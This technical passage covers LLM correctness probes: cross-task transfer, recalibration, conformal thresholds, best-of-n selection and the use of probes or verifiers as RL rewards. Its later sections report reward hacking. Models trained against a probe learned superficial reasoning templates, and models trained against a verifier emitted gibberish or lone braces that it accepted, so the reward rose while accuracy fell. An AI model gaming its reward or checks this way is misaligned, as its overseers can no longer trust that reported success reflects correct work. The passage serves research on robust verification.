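Finding a signal on two tasks doesn't show that the same probe would work on both. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers to TriviaQA questions and trained probes on the activations at the line break just after each answer. Among wrong answers, the probe predicted whether the model would go on to reject its answer with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best combination of stated confidence and token probabilities. When the model replaced a wrong answer, the probe also gave some indication of whether the new one would be right (0.614, against 0.475). They found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis on MNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A probe trained on TriviaQA might still not work on MNLI, or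 the reverse, and transfer in one direction doesn't guarantee transfer in the other.

A small example shows how transfer can succeed one way and fail the other. Suppose that a probe can read two features of the activations on tasks A and B. The first tracks correctness equally well on both tasks, with its averages for right and wrong answers 1.2 standard deviations apart. The second tracks the length of the answer. On task B, length predicts errors just as well as the first feature does. On task A, length has nothing to do with correctness and varies five times as much. If the features are independent, the AUROCs are:

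| | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Trained on B | 0.57 | 0.88 |

The probe trained on A does not use length and transfers to B without loss. The probe trained on B does better on its own task but fails on A, because it gives both features equal weight and the variation in length on A obscures the useful feature. Anyone who tested only from B to A would conclude that the tasks have almost nothing in common, although they share a feature that is enough for an AUROC of 0.80.

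Something similar may explain why LiLaVe transferred better from linear equations to MATH than in the other direction. But transfer between the medical exams MedQA and MedMCQA was poor both ways, at 0.561 and 0.607.

If a misleading cue is the problem, training on varied data should help, because the training set then includes examples where the cue doesn't work. Mishra and colleagues found a small effect like this. Dividing the same 400 training questions among all four styles raised the probe's AUROC from 0.631 to 0.663 on clinical shorthand and from 0.728 to 0.767 on patients' wording. It lowered AUROC on textbook prose from 0.780 to 0.763.

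## Adjusting a GSM8K confidence score for harder problems

Refitting a probe requires graded answers to the new problems. It takes less work to keep the old score and change only the probability it stands for, so that a 0.9 chance of being correct might become 0.6. In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) took a score learned on GSM8K and tried this on problems from level 3 of MATH's five difficulty levels. They used eight answers per problem from each of two small open models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B.

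### Squared risk and isotonic regression

Their measure is squared risk, which is the Brier score when every answer is either right or wrong. Giving every answer 0.5 yields a risk of 0.25 whatever the model's accuracy, so a score with a risk above 0.25 is worse than a constant 0.5 when read as a probability.

Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing map from old scores to new ones with the lowest mean squared error. Suppose equal numbers of answers have scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and 20%, 50%, 40% and 70% of them, respectively, are correct. Mapping 0.7 to 0.5 and 0.8 to 0.4 would reverse their order, so both groups get the average of 0.5 and 0.4. The new scores are 0.2, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.7.

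### Using a probe's predictions in place of labels

Ordinary isotonic regression needs to know which answers are right. Dey and colleagues' method, probe-anchored isotonic calibration (PAIC), puts a probe's predictions where the labels would go:

1. Train a probe on graded answers to source problems. Here the source was 1,555 MATH problems from levels 1 and 2, with 12,440 answers. The probe's inputs were the GSM8K score and 32 numbers with which the GSM8K-trained scorer represents each answer.
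2. Collect answers to target problems without grading them. Here these were answers to 777 level 3 problems. Record the old score and the probe's prediction for each answer.
3. Fit an isotonic regression that predicts the probe's output from the old score, giving each problem equal weight.
4. Put the probe aside. New answers need only the old score and the map.

PAIC therefore needs unlabelled problems from the target and labelled ones from somewhere else. It also needs the probe's errors on the target to average out at each value of the old score. If the probe is 0.1 too high for half of the answers scored 0.9 and 0.1 too low for the other half, the map still gives the right value. A constant error doesn't cancel in this way. In a simulation with three equally accurate probes, adding unlabelled problems reduced the excess risk almost to zero for two of them, but the third, which was always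 0.08 too high, kept an excess risk of about 0.0064, the square of 0.08.

Nobody can check this condition without target labels. On level 3 it failed in the highest score range, where the probe overestimated the share of right answers by 0.068 for Llama and 0.049 for Qwen. A probe trained on easier problems is likely to overestimate the share of right answers on harder ones, and PAIC carries that error into the map.

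### Results on level 3

Dey and colleagues compared the adjustments on 1,842 other level 3 problems.

| Score | Needed from level 3 | Llama, squared risk | Qwen, squared risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K score, unchanged | Nothing | 0.301 | 0.163 |
| Isotonic map from source labels | Nothing | 0.238 | 0.150 |
| PAIC fitted on source problems | Nothing | 0.238 | 0.151 |
| PAIC fitted on level 3 problems | Unlabelled problems | 0.232 | 0.151 |
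| Direct probe | Nothing, but it reads the 32 numbers for every answer | 0.215 | 0.151 |

The direct probe is the probe from step 1 used alone. It was trained on graded answers to easier MATH problems and uses GSM8K only through the scorer that supplies its inputs. The "source labels" in the second row come from the same MATH problems. Most of Llama's improvement, from 0.301 to 0.238, therefore depends on having those graded MATH answers, and someone with labels only for GSM8K can't expect the same improvement.

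The unlabelled level 3 problems lowered Llama's risk by a further 0.006, a small but statistically clear improvement. Risk fell most on intermediate algebra and precalculus, but rose by 0.005 on prealgebra. For Qwen, the level 3 problems made no detectable difference, and PAIC remained slightly worse than the map from source labels. Qwen's direct probe also did no better than the adjusted scores, so its extra inputs did not help.

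A tiny change in the map can still change many decisions. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as reviewing an answer, the user should accept answers with at least a 90% chance of being right. With PAIC fitted on source problems, Qwen's highest adjusted score was 0.900015, and 73% of answers passed. After the refit on level 3, the highest was 0.899516, and none passed. The first map had evidently given almost three-quarters of the answers the same score. Reviewing them all was probably better, because the probe's overestimate suggests that only about 85% of them were right.

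### With labels from GSM8K alone

A separate experiment by Dey and colleagues is closer to the usual situation. It adjusted a confidence score that averaged the probabilities the model gave to its answer tokens. The probe was a set of decision trees that took as input a compressed version of the activations at the end of the answer and statistics of the token probabilities. All the source labels came from 500 GSM8K problems, and the test problems came from MATH.

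| Score | Llama, squared risk | Qwen, squared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability, unchanged | 0.247 | 0.176 |
| Isotonic map from GSM8K labels | 0.238 | 0.185 |
| PAIC with 500 unlabelled MATH problems | 0.219 | 0.165 |
| Isotonic map from 250 labelled MATH problems | 0.219 | 0.160 |
| Direct probe trained on GSM8K | 0.200 | 0.148 |

Adjusting Qwen's score with GSM8K labels made it worse than leaving it unadjusted. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) suggests this can happen when scores are wrong in opposite directions on the two datasets. In its tests, an adjustment learned on another dataset sometimes beat one fitted on the new data, provided the scores on both were wrong in the same direction. If scores are too low on GSM8K and too high on MATH, an adjustment learned on GSM8K raises MATH scores that should be lowered.

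For Llama, PAIC used no MATH labels but matched a map fitted on 250 labelled MATH problems. This result depended on the kind of probe. With a linear probe, Llama's risk was 0.235, and doubling the number of labelled GSM8K problems raised it to 0.249, slightly above the risk with the unchanged score. The unlabelled problems don't show which probe to trust.

Dey and colleagues use a betting test on labelled target problems to check whether an adjustment has helped. The stake starts at 1, grows with each problem on which the new score has the lower squared error, and shrinks otherwise. If the new score is no better, the stake isn't expected to grow, so the chance that it ends at 20 or more is at most 5%. A user testing one candidate adopts the new score only if the stake reaches 20, and the threshold rises in proportion to the number of candidates. In replays of their data, the test led to a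 real improvement being adopted 67% of the time with 250 labelled problems and 79% with 500. More than 99% of adoptions were of predictors with richer inputs, such as the direct probe. A user who can run the probe on every answer has little reason to compress it into a map of the old score.

### Why a rising map can't improve the ranking

The gap between PAIC and the direct probe has a simple explanation. A map of one score has to treat all answers with the same score alike, and a rising map also has to keep the order of the rest. Suppose a model answers 200 algebra and 200 geometry problems:

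| Old score | Algebra, right | Geometry, right | Both, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 30% |

The best map sends 0.9 to 0.6 and 0.7 to 0.3. Its probabilities are then exactly right on average, but the ranking is the same as before:

| Score used | Squared risk | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Old score | 0.350 | 0.65 |
| Best rising map of the old score | 0.225 | 0.65 |
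| Old score and topic together | 0.185 | 0.78 |

An algebra answer scored 0.7 is more likely to be right than a geometry answer scored 0.9, and no rising map can put it first. Dey and colleagues express this as a sum. For a map $\tau$ of the old score $P$, where $q(P)$ is the true share of right answers at that score,

$$\text{risk} = N + I + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\tau(P)-q(P))^2\bigr]$$

$N$ is the uncertainty that remains even with all the available inputs, here 0.185. $I$ is the information missing from the score, here 0.04. The last term, the error in the probabilities, starts at 0.125, and the best map reduces it to zero without changing $N$ or $I$.

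There is a further loss when the true share of correct answers doesn't rise with the score. If three equally common scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 have true shares of 0%, 100% and 50%, isotonic regression assigns 0.75 to both of the upper groups, leaving an excess risk of 1/24. Merging groups creates ties, which can change AUROC slightly, but it never ranks a lower-scored answer above a higher-scored one.

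Adjustment therefore best suits cases like the MATH probe on AIME, which ranked answers nearly as well as a refitted probe but gave probabilities that were far too high. It cannot fix a score that no longer ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports such a case in biomedical question answering, where a large increase in difficulty lowered the AUROC of the model's confidence to about 0.5.

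### The same answer in a different presentation

Dey and colleagues built puzzles about red tokens that people add to, remove from or move between crates. Each model answered the original version once. The researchers then renamed the crates and other entities, reordered the facts or added irrelevant context, and paired every new version with the same old answer. Because the answer stayed equally correct, any change in the self-judgement score would come from the wording of the problem rather than the quality of the answer.

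| Score on the altered versions | Llama, squared risk | Qwen, squared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Self-judgement, unchanged | 0.296 | 0.377 |
| Isotonic map from original versions | 0.248 | 0.242 |
| PAIC fitted on original versions | 0.246 | 0.244 |
| PAIC fitted on altered versions | 0.251 | 0.247 |
| Isotonic map from altered versions | 0.246 | 0.241 |
| Direct probe trained on altered versions | 0.236 | 0.223 |

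For both models, PAIC had a higher risk when fitted on the altered versions than on the originals. Its underlying probe was trained only on original versions, so the probe's predictions on altered ones may have been biased. PAIC did worse than the alternative in all six main comparisons, and clearly worse in four. The adjusted scores all had risks close to 0.25, the risk of assigning 0.5 to every answer.

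Training a probe on reused labels worked best here. Because the answers stay the same, 2,400 graded answers provide 7,200 labelled examples across the three kinds of alteration. This works when the user knows in advance how the presentation will change, but it wouldn't help with MATH, where the problems themselves are new.

### Conformal guarantees

Conformal methods use labelled problems to choose a threshold that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, do this for Qwen3 models that reason within a fixed token limit. They score an answer's uncertainty by averaging the surprise (the negative log probability) of its most surprising 10% of tokens. With $n$ labelled problems and a tolerated rate $\alpha$ of wrong submissions, they compute

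$$j=\lfloor (n+1)\,\alpha\rfloor$$

and set the threshold at the $j$-th lowest uncertainty among the wrong answers. The model submits only answers below it. With 199 problems and $\alpha=0.05$, $j$ is 10, so the threshold lets through nine wrong answers, or 4.5% of the problems.

The model is guaranteed to submit wrong answers to at most 5% of new problems on average. This guarantee requires the labelled and new problems to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change any probabilities, as when both are drawn at random from one pool. It holds even if the score ranks answers poorly, though the model then withholds more of them.

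On the olympiad-level problems in Omni-MATH, setting the threshold with a few hundred labelled problems from the same benchmark cut Qwen3-8B's wrong submissions from 30.3% of problems to 5.8%. However, the guarantee limits wrong submissions as a share of all problems, including those where the model withholds its answer. The model withheld most of its answers and submitted right ones for about 16.6% of problems, so roughly a quarter of its submitted answers were wrong.

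A threshold set on GSM8K would have no such guarantee on MATH. In Gulati and Wunder's experiments, Llama 3.1 8B answered 18% of GSM8K problems and 49% of MATH problems incorrectly. A threshold that accepts wrong answers to 5% of GSM8K problems accepts 28% of the model's wrong answers on GSM8K. If wrong answers on MATH had the same distribution of scores, that threshold would accept wrong answers to about 14% of MATH problems.

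Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, measured such failures on tasks like extracting names and answering questions. The target there is stricter, since it limits the share of errors among the answers released. When the model's error rate on the new dataset exceeded the target, thresholds from another dataset missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers. Updating the threshold after each graded answer didn't fix this. Kotte also gives the minimum share of answers that any method must withhold to bring an error rate $\mu$ down to $\alpha$:

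$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

For Llama on MATH and a target of 10%, this is 43%, even with a perfect ranking.

*Online Reasoning Calibration* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a related guarantee to a probe used to decide when to stop a chain of reasoning. The probe's weights are adjusted at each step. The proof assumes that calibration and test problems come from the same distribution, although the abstract describes the probe's confidence estimates as valid under distribution shift. With an error target of 10% and a threshold calibrated on a mix of maths problems, the error rate was at most 2.3% on MATH problems but 21% to 30% on GPQA-Diamond science questions. These rates leave out problems that the model never solves, so they understate how often a user would get a wrong answer.

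Some methods try to restore the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration problems that resemble the new ones. As Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, the basic version assumes that the relation between a prompt and its right answer stays the same, and that the user knows how much more common each prompt is in the new data than in the old. Nobody can estimate that ratio reliably for raw text, so they estimate it from vectors that represent the prompts' meaning and limit the influence of extreme values.

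Weighting also requires the two sets of problems to overlap. When Dey and colleagues used similar weights to adjust GSM8K scores for MATH, a classifier could tell the two benchmarks apart almost perfectly. The weights were concentrated on so few problems that 500 labelled ones gave an effective sample size of only 46 for Llama and 27 for Qwen. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) covers a milder case, where the new data contains familiar kinds of problem in different proportions. Its guarantees depend on a classifier that identifies each problem's kind and gives reliable probabilities.

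Calibration also depends on the model's settings. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models on unchanged tasks and found that changing the temperature or numerical precision could invalidate the calibration. A developer who calibrates on the right problems at 16-bit precision would therefore need to calibrate again before running the model at 8 bits.

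## Selecting answers and training models by a probe's score

In the experiments so far, new problems, new wording or new model settings caused the shift. Using a score to select answers or train the model also causes a shift, even if the problems stay the same. The highest-scoring of many answers is unusual, and its chance of being right may be unusual too. If developers train the model on the score, its answers move towards whatever scores highly, whether or not it is right.

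### The top score among n answers

Best-of-n depends on within-problem ranking, because all the candidates answer the same problem. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 48% of its attempts, and a verifier's scores fall into three groups:

| Score | Share of attempts | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 20% |
| High | 45% | 80% |
| Very high | 5% | 40% |

The last group consists mostly of smooth solutions with a mistake that the verifier misses. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the accuracy of best-of-n in such cases. If $R_b$ is the share of attempts that score in group $b$ or lower, and $q_b$ is the share of right answers in group $b$, then

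$$P_n=\sum_b \bigl(R_b^{\,n}-R_{b-1}^{\,n}\bigr)\,q_b$$

The bracket is the chance that the best-scoring attempt falls in group $b$.

| Attempts | At least one is right | Selected answer is wrong with a very high score | Selected answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 3% | 48% |
| 4 | 93% | 11% | 69% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 34% | 58% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 58% | 42% |

When the verifier selects the highest-scoring of 64 attempts, it is right 42% of the time, which is worse than picking an answer at random. Within-problem AUROC barely reflects this failure. If 80% of the answers the verifier scores very high were right, best-of-64 accuracy would rise from 42% to 80%, but AUROC would rise only from 0.76 to 0.80.

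Choosing the highest-scoring answer from more attempts can lower accuracy on a problem only if, over some range of scores, higher-scoring answers are less often right. Otherwise, extra attempts either raise accuracy or leave it unchanged.

Selection can also make a probe badly calibrated without changing accuracy. Suppose a model always solves half of its problems and never solves the others. A probe scores 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones at 0.9, and all other answers at 0.1. The probe is perfectly calibrated on single answers. But if the highest-scoring of 16 attempts is selected for each problem, the selected answer scores 0.9 on almost every solvable problem and on 81% of the unsolvable ones. Only 55% of the selected answers that score 0.9 are right. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) calculates ECE over the selected answers alone, which would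 reveal this.

In the earliest work on GSM8K, in 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy with a 6-billion-parameter verifier rose until they sampled about 400 solutions per problem, then began to fall. They suggested that a wider search eventually turns up wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Taking a vote among the top-ranked solutions helped. This worked best with the top three to five when they sampled 100 solutions, and with about the top 30 when they sampled 3,200.

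### Voting with LiLaVe's scores

Weighted voting adds up the scores of all the attempts that reach the same final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Suppose a model answers the hotel problem from GSM-Symbolic seven times. Three attempts give the right answer of 18 dollars, each with a score of 0.8. Four leave out the discount and give 24 dollars, with scores of 0.95, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.35. Best-of-n picks 24 because one of those attempts has the highest score, 0.95, and plain majority voting picks 24 by four votes to three. Weighted voting picks 18 because its scores add up to 2.4, compared with 2.0 for 24.

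Piotrowski and colleagues compared the three methods with up to 16 of Llama 3.1 8B's answers per problem, sampled at temperature 1. Weighted voting was the most accurate on GSM-Symbolic, P2, MATH and the linear equations, whatever the number of answers. Its lead was largest on MATH. On GSM-Symbolic and P2, it was only slightly more accurate than plain voting, and the difference shrank as the number of answers grew. With more answers, best-of-n fell behind plain voting too. Piotrowski and colleagues suspect that, as in Cobbe and colleagues' experiment, larger samples contain more wrong answers that the verifier scores highly.

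The probe used on GSM-Symbolic and P2 was trained on GSM8K, and the one used on MATH was trained on MATH. So the scores improved on plain voting the most on a benchmark its probe was trained on. The benchmarks differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the training data alone.

All three methods fell far short of perfect selection, which picks a right answer whenever the sample contains one. Iyengar found a large gap on 128 MATH problems, where thousands of attempts by Llama 3 8B included a right answer for 98% of the problems but majority voting stayed near 43%.

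Voting can't find a right answer that the model rarely gives, but best-of-n with a strong verifier can, as *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out. Which method is better depends on the verifier and the problems. One score that Iyengar tested combines many language-model judges and reward models. Picking the answer with the highest combined score was 86% to 93% accurate on MATH problems, compared with about 81% for accepting answers by the judges' verdicts. On GPQA's science questions, it was only about 43% accurate, compared with 46% to 49% for using a single judge's verdict.

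Iyengar's solution is to grade a small pilot, typically 32 answers to each of a set of problems, and use the results to choose the models, the number of attempts and the amount of checking. In each test, at least one version of this method came within about 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight. But the pilot and test problems came from the same benchmark, so settings chosen from a pilot on GSM8K might not be right for MATH.

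Training can also target within-problem ranking directly. Li and Zhu trained their verifiers only on pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same problem, with scores $s_i$ and $s_j$, by minimising the average of

$$\log\bigl(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\bigr)$$

Recognising hard problems doesn't reduce this loss. In 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, these verifiers chose among eight answers at least as well as a text-based verifier about 27 times their size.

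Replacing the solver can shift the scores even if the problems don't change. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score wrong answers from the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. Under 16 of the reward models, the 70B model's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often than the 8B model's. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold for each solver so that 90% of its right answers passed. Training changes the solver at every step, so a threshold or probe that suited the original model may not suit the trained one.

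### A probe as the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a problem, each answer receives a reward, and an update makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. A common version compares the reward $r_i$ of each of $G$ answers with the average reward of the others:

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

If $A_i$ is positive, the update makes the answer more likely; if it is negative, less likely.

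*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project for a Stanford course, tests what happens when a correctness probe supplies the reward. It uses two small models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The task is Countdown, where the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target, using each number once. For example, 97, 46 and 11 make 62 as 97 − 46 + 11. A short program can check any answer exactly.

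They first trained the 0.5B model for 100 steps with this program as the reward, then fitted a logistic regression probe to its activations at the end of the reasoning. On held-out problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.982 overall and averaged about 0.93 within individual problems. Using the probe to choose among 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. A similar probe on the 1.5B model had an AUROC of 0.974, and using it to choose answers raised accuracy by 8.6 points.

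Yeung and Ramaswamy then trained only the 0.5B model for 100 steps, with the probe's output as the sole reward. One run started from the model they had already trained with the program, and the other from the model before that training. They recorded the program's scores but did not use them for training. In the table, the program gives 1 for a right answer and 0.1 for a wrong equation that it can read.

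| Step | Already trained: probe | Already trained: program | Not yet trained: probe | Not yet trained: program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

In a separate test of the first answer in each solution, accuracy fell from 55.0% to 23.6% in the first run and from 29.0% to 7.3% in the second. By the end, the probe rated almost every solution as correct.

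In the second run, the model learned to make its solutions look carefully reasoned. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven marks of orderly reasoning, such as "step by step", numbered steps and claims to have verified the result. Among solutions by the model trained with the program, 15% had at least three of these marks, and the number of marks correlated with correctness at 0.32. After training on the probe, every solution had at least three, and the correlation was 0.03. In one of these solutions, the model had to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, and answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84.

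The formula for $A_i$ may explain why the first run held steady for 30 steps and then collapsed. While the average score is about 0.5, a right answer scored 0.85 gets a positive $A_i$, so the update makes it more likely. Once seven of eight answers follow a template that scores 0.99, the same right answer gets 0.85 − 0.99 = −0.14 and becomes less likely. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a mathematical account of when training raises a verifier's reward while lowering correctness.

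The template may not explain the whole rise. The probe read activations from a copy of the model, which Yeung and Ramaswamy replaced with the latest version each round. Training could therefore change the activations for a given text, so that they no longer matched those used to fit the probe. Scoring the final solutions with the original model's activations would show how much of the rise came from the text.

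They also claim that training turned the probe's direction into one that controls accuracy. Before the collapse, pushing the activations along this direction had no more effect than pushing them in a random one. Afterwards, accuracy was 8.3 points higher with this push than with a random one. The evidence is weak because the test used only about 100 partial solutions, the difference is at most about two standard errors, and when the push was twice as large, accuracy was 5.2 points lower than with a random one.

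### Verifier models as the reward in maths

The same failure occurs with larger models and full verifier models. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained Qwen2.5 7B on maths problems with several kinds of reward. Their verifiers' task was easier than a correctness probe's, because they were given the reference answer and only had to check whether the model's answer matched it.

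The simplest reward came from hand-written matching rules. Answers the rules accepted were almost always right, but on one difficult dataset the rules rejected 22% of the right answers, mostly because of unfamiliar formats. Huang and colleagues had a 1.5B language model recheck the rejected answers, which raised the trained model's average accuracy over six benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%.

They then fine-tuned the 1.5B verifier. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, it now accepted 62% of the right answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were right, up from 68%. But using the improved verifier as a reward gave worse results. After about 450 training steps, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's independent grades of the same answers fell steeply. The trained model's accuracy peaked at only 55.6%. On a second training set, accuracy dropped from 58.7% to 55.5%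 with the fine-tuned verifier.

The trained model had found answers that contained no mathematics but that the verifier still accepted. Most were either a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or long runs of gibberish. A fixed test set may not include any such answers, so the verifier's accuracy on that set is a poor guide to whether it will accept them.

Huang and colleagues then tested many verifiers on 13 kinds of deliberately bad answer. The fine-tuned verifier accepted 35% of answers that opened with a misleading assurance, up from 22% before fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the verifier also accepted 24% of answers made up of meaningless symbols. The model trained using that version never exploited this weakness, but the researchers suspect a stronger model would have.

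One verifier, xVerify 3B, held up well, accepting about 1% or less of each of the main kinds of bad answer. When it supplied the second opinion in training, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades throughout. xVerify gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning. Huang and colleagues recommend verifiers of this type because a misleading answer can also influence any reasoning written before the verdict. But the lack of written reasoning may not explain xVerify's result, since it also had different training data, and Yeung and Ramaswamy's probe wrote no reasoning either.

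### Designs that keep the exact check

Yeung and Ramaswamy tried two ways of using the probe in training without letting it replace the program. In the first, the reward is the probe's score multiplied by the program's, so a wrong answer gets at most 0.1. In the second, the model writes eight answers, the probe picks four of them for training, and the program supplies their rewards.

Neither run collapsed. First-answer accuracy was 61.1% with the product and 59.8% with the selection, compared with 58.3% for the program alone. Neither gain was statistically significant when each problem was counted once. With selection, the average number of answers per solution fell from 1.83 to 0.91, which Yeung and Ramaswamy describe as learning to commit early. An average of 0.91 means at least 9% of the solutions contained no answer.

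The product can still reward a wrong answer more than a right one. A right answer that the probe scores at 0.05 earns 0.05, while a wrong answer scored at 0.9 earns 0.09. Both designs also need an exact check, so they can't be used for tasks where the probe would be the only source of reward.

A third design uses the probe only as a baseline, the number that training subtracts from each reward. The reward still comes from the program, and the probe's predictions for the other answers replace their average reward in the formula for $A_i$. If the baseline $b$ doesn't depend on the answer $y$ that it applies to, its average contribution to the update is zero:

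$$\mathbb{E}_y\bigl[b\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\bigr]=b\,\nabla\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to problem $x$, and $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. A poor baseline makes the updates noisier but doesn't change their average, so training doesn't reward the model for raising the probe's score.

Yeung and Ramaswamy only describe this design. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, ran a version of it on Qwen3 4B and OLMo 3 7B, with 92,000 problems in maths, code, science and three other areas. The model writes two answers to each problem, and a linear probe on the activations from one answer supplies the baseline for the other. The probe predicts the model's average reward on the problem, not whether a particular answer is right. A probe that detects only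 difficulty therefore suits this role well, even though it is useless for best-of-n.

Choi and colleagues also refit the probe at every step on recent answers, so that it still fits the activations as they change. With the same amount of computation, their method outperformed DAPO, a leading method that samples eight answers per problem and uses the answers' average reward as the baseline.
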